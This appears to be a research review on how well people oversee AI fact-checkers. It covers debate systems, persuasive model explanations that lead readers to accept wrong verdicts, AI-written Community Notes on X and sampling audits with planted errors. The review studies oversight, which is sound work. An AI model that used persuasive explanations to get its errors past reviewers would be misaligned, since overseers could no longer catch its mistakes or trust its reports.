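Early results were discouraging. *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which people judged political headlines with or without fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The model debunked false headlines reasonably well, but its fact-checks did not make readers significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it mislabelled a true headline, readers believed that headline less. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper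 and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's explanations let people check claims quickly but made them more likely to accept false claims that the model supported. Later experiments with better models found the same problem.

### When the explanation is wrong

Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a system called ED2D in *Beyond Detection*. Two teams of GPT-4o agents debate a claim using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of model judges decides whether it is true. ED2D correctly classified 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had covered in the first half of 2025.

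Two hundred people then each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half received claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the other half received claims that it had got wrong. Within each half, 25 people saw each of the four displays listed in the table. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly.

| Display | Claims ED2D got right | Claims ED2D got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 65.5% | 64.2% |
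| ED2D's verdict, debate and evidence | 80.8% | 47.0% |
| Snopes article | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 71.8% |

Han and colleagues conclude that ED2D persuades about as well as experts when it is right, although Snopes was six points ahead. When ED2D was wrong, its readers did 17 points worse than people with no help. They also believed false claims more strongly, at 4.44 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.80. Readers of a correct Snopes article did ten points worse when they also saw ED2D's wrong explanation.

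These readers could see the whole debate and the retrieved evidence, but the extra material did not protect them from error. They also knew that explanations might be unreliable, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

ED2D is usually right, so it would still help on average. Across all 448 claims, these figures imply an accuracy of about 73% with ED2D and 65% without it. But someone who copied every ED2D verdict would score 77.9%. Per 100 claims, readers would correct about 10 of the system's errors but overrule about 15 of its correct verdicts.

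### Arguments for both sides

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 themselves, whereas ED2D's readers saw a debate that had already ended in a verdict. Half the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In another 448, a single GPT-4o advisor argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time.

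Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single advisor lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest for people with mainstream views, who were 71% accurate after a debate and 56% accurate after hearing one advisor. Sceptics also did better with debate, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single advisor. Someone who always answered "50% sure" would score 0.25, which is better than people did with the single advisor.

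How debate compares with an advisor depends heavily on how often the advisor is wrong. The published counts imply that people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the advisor argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it didn't. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable advisor, one that was right about 70% of the time would match debate, and one right 80% of the time would beat it by four or five points. Debate is therefore most useful on claims where nobody knows how reliable the fact-checker is.

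### Source passages or a model's explanation

Irons and colleagues compared showing people explanations with showing them the sources. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a second model.

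| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But the group with explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as the group with passages. The fourth row follows from the two above it, because 30% of the answers were wrong:

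share caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − share accepted) ÷ 0.6

Overall accuracy doesn't show this because people who accept nearly every answer are right about nearly all the correct ones. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been 92% accurate and the passage group 84%. A company that compared displays by overall accuracy could easily choose the one that leads people to miss the most errors.

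The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. Readers who saw the explanations also couldn't open the article. A system that wrote more neutral explanations might do less harm.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), largely by the team that interviewed fact-checkers about their needs, tested 208 members of the public. They saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group got no explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents. The verdict was wrong for half the claims, and participants chose whether to use it or do more research.

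Readers used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. For wrong verdicts, the rate was 39% with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither, and the type of explanation had no significant effect. An explanation may therefore mislead readers less when the evidence is next to it. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped.

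Putting the documents on the same screen probably made people more likely to read them. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Explanations lowered the share of participants who opened every document from 83% to about 56%.

### Trust, practice and professionals

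People who trusted the AI more did not check it better. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the group that trusted the AI's answers most caught the fewest errors, though it trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted their articles or passages. Warren and colleagues found that people with more trust in the system followed its advice more and used the evidence less. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied trust in 291 American adults and found that it depended on how strongly the interface triggered a favourable assumption about machines, so a display can raise trust without helping people find mistakes.

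It is unclear whether people improve with practice. After one session, ED2D's readers judged ten new claims without help and got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for people who had never seen an explanation. But in a month-long MIT study of 67 people, participants' unaided performance on new items declined, even though they were 21% more accurate at detecting false information with a chatbot's help, according to Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification*. MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of them felt they were improving while they got worse. The longer study is more relevant to someone who reviews verdicts every day, though it is small and its participants had a chatbot rather than a record to inspect.

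None of these experiments tested professional fact-checkers. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) describes how professionals use these tools, not whether they catch the tools' errors. Professionals know which sources to distrust and have reputations to protect, so they would probably do better than people recruited online. The models in these experiments are also well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

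None of these experiments gave people an evidence ledger or a trace graph, so they don't measure whether such records help an auditor find more errors. The results for passages are encouraging because a ledger points to passages. But a ledger also contains a model's judgement of each passage, and readers may accept that judgement as readily as they accepted explanations.

### AI-written notes on X

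The largest public test of people reviewing automated fact-checks is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) describes a system in which people and models both write notes, but only people rate them.

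Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to the public in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people running them as hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's own team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the company's Community Writer produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026.

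#### What readers and raters see

A note contains a few sentences and usually one or two links. The links don't point to a particular passage or show what else the search found. According to Miller and colleagues, a label identifies AI-written notes on the rating form and each note's detail page.

Before raters see a new AI writer's notes, software checks the writer's 50 most recent submissions. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small model also predicts whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks establishes that a linked page supports the note. The Community Writer does have its own check for posts with pictures or video, which uses a model to compare screenshots of the post and the cited pages.

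The links may also lead to secondary sources. DiResta built an AI writer that drafts notes on election rumours and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. When they do, the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has published. DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

Human review stops some errors. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a since-deleted post, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Raters also rejected a note that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term.

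#### What the ratings measure

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts over seven months. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. Among notes that went through a full review, R Street reports a success rate of 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. This second measure can overstate the success of a writer that withdraws weak notes early, as the Community Writer now does, sometimes after only three ratings.

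Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes became public more often (18.0% compared with 13.1%). One reason for the different result is that AI writers could work only on posts that users had already flagged. These posts attract raters, which helps AI notes in platform-wide comparisons, but on the same posts human notes usually came first and collected more ratings.

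Individual ratings favoured the AI's notes. Raters near the political centre scored them about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes. When people rated both kinds of note on the same post, they gave them the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining comparisons.

When raters gave reasons, they credited the AI notes with good sources more often than the human notes (58% compared with 51%) and called them biased less often. But among critical ratings, they marked the AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). They were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke literally. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come from their sources and tone rather than from fewer perceived errors.

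These figures measure whether raters found a note helpful. They don't show whether the raters opened the linked page or whether the page supports the note. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes predate the AI writers. To measure the accuracy of AI notes, somebody would have to check a random sample against their sources.

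Requiring agreement also keeps accurate notes from appearing. DiResta describes false claims about vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election that officials and the Associated Press disputed. People and AI systems both wrote notes on the claims, but none appeared. In October 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it had identified about the US midterm elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure covers both human and AI notes and doesn't measure their accuracy.

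### Reading everything, or a sample

Raters' attention is scarce on X. A note needs about ten ratings to become public, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. An auditor of a fact-checker has the same problem on a smaller scale. Checking one extracted answer took less than a minute in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and judging one claim with AI debaters or an advisor took about 11 minutes.

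Reading a full record takes longer. The largest evidence packet that Pavlíček and colleagues allow is about 2,700 words, which takes 11 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading every candidate from one search could take more than an hour. For 1,000 verdicts, reading the packets alone could take over 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work.

Checking a random sample takes much less time. If 5% of a system's verdicts are wrong, an auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen verdicts without making a mistake has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 11 minutes per verdict, that is about 11 hours of reading.

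In the experiments, the group shown passages caught 81% of errors, and the group shown explanations caught 40%. The auditor would need 73 verdicts at the first rate and 149 at the second. These catch rates come from a simpler task, so the exact numbers are only illustrative, but a poor display could easily double the number of verdicts an audit needs.

Reviewers can measure their own catch rate if someone secretly adds known errors to the sample. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and find real errors in 3% of the other verdicts. The best estimate of the true error rate is then 3% ÷ 0.6, or 5%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a test that used only easy errors, such as a swapped country, would overstate how often reviewers catch harder ones, such as a missing source.

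The sample should also include verdicts that seem safe. In the evidence-ledger test by Chen and colleagues, a fifth of the claims that the agent did not flag had a problem, so reviewing only the doubtful cases saves time but can miss errors. An auditor could take most of the sample from flagged verdicts and those that could harm a named person, and draw the rest at random from everything else. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its share of all verdicts, because flagged verdicts will contain more errors than the rest.
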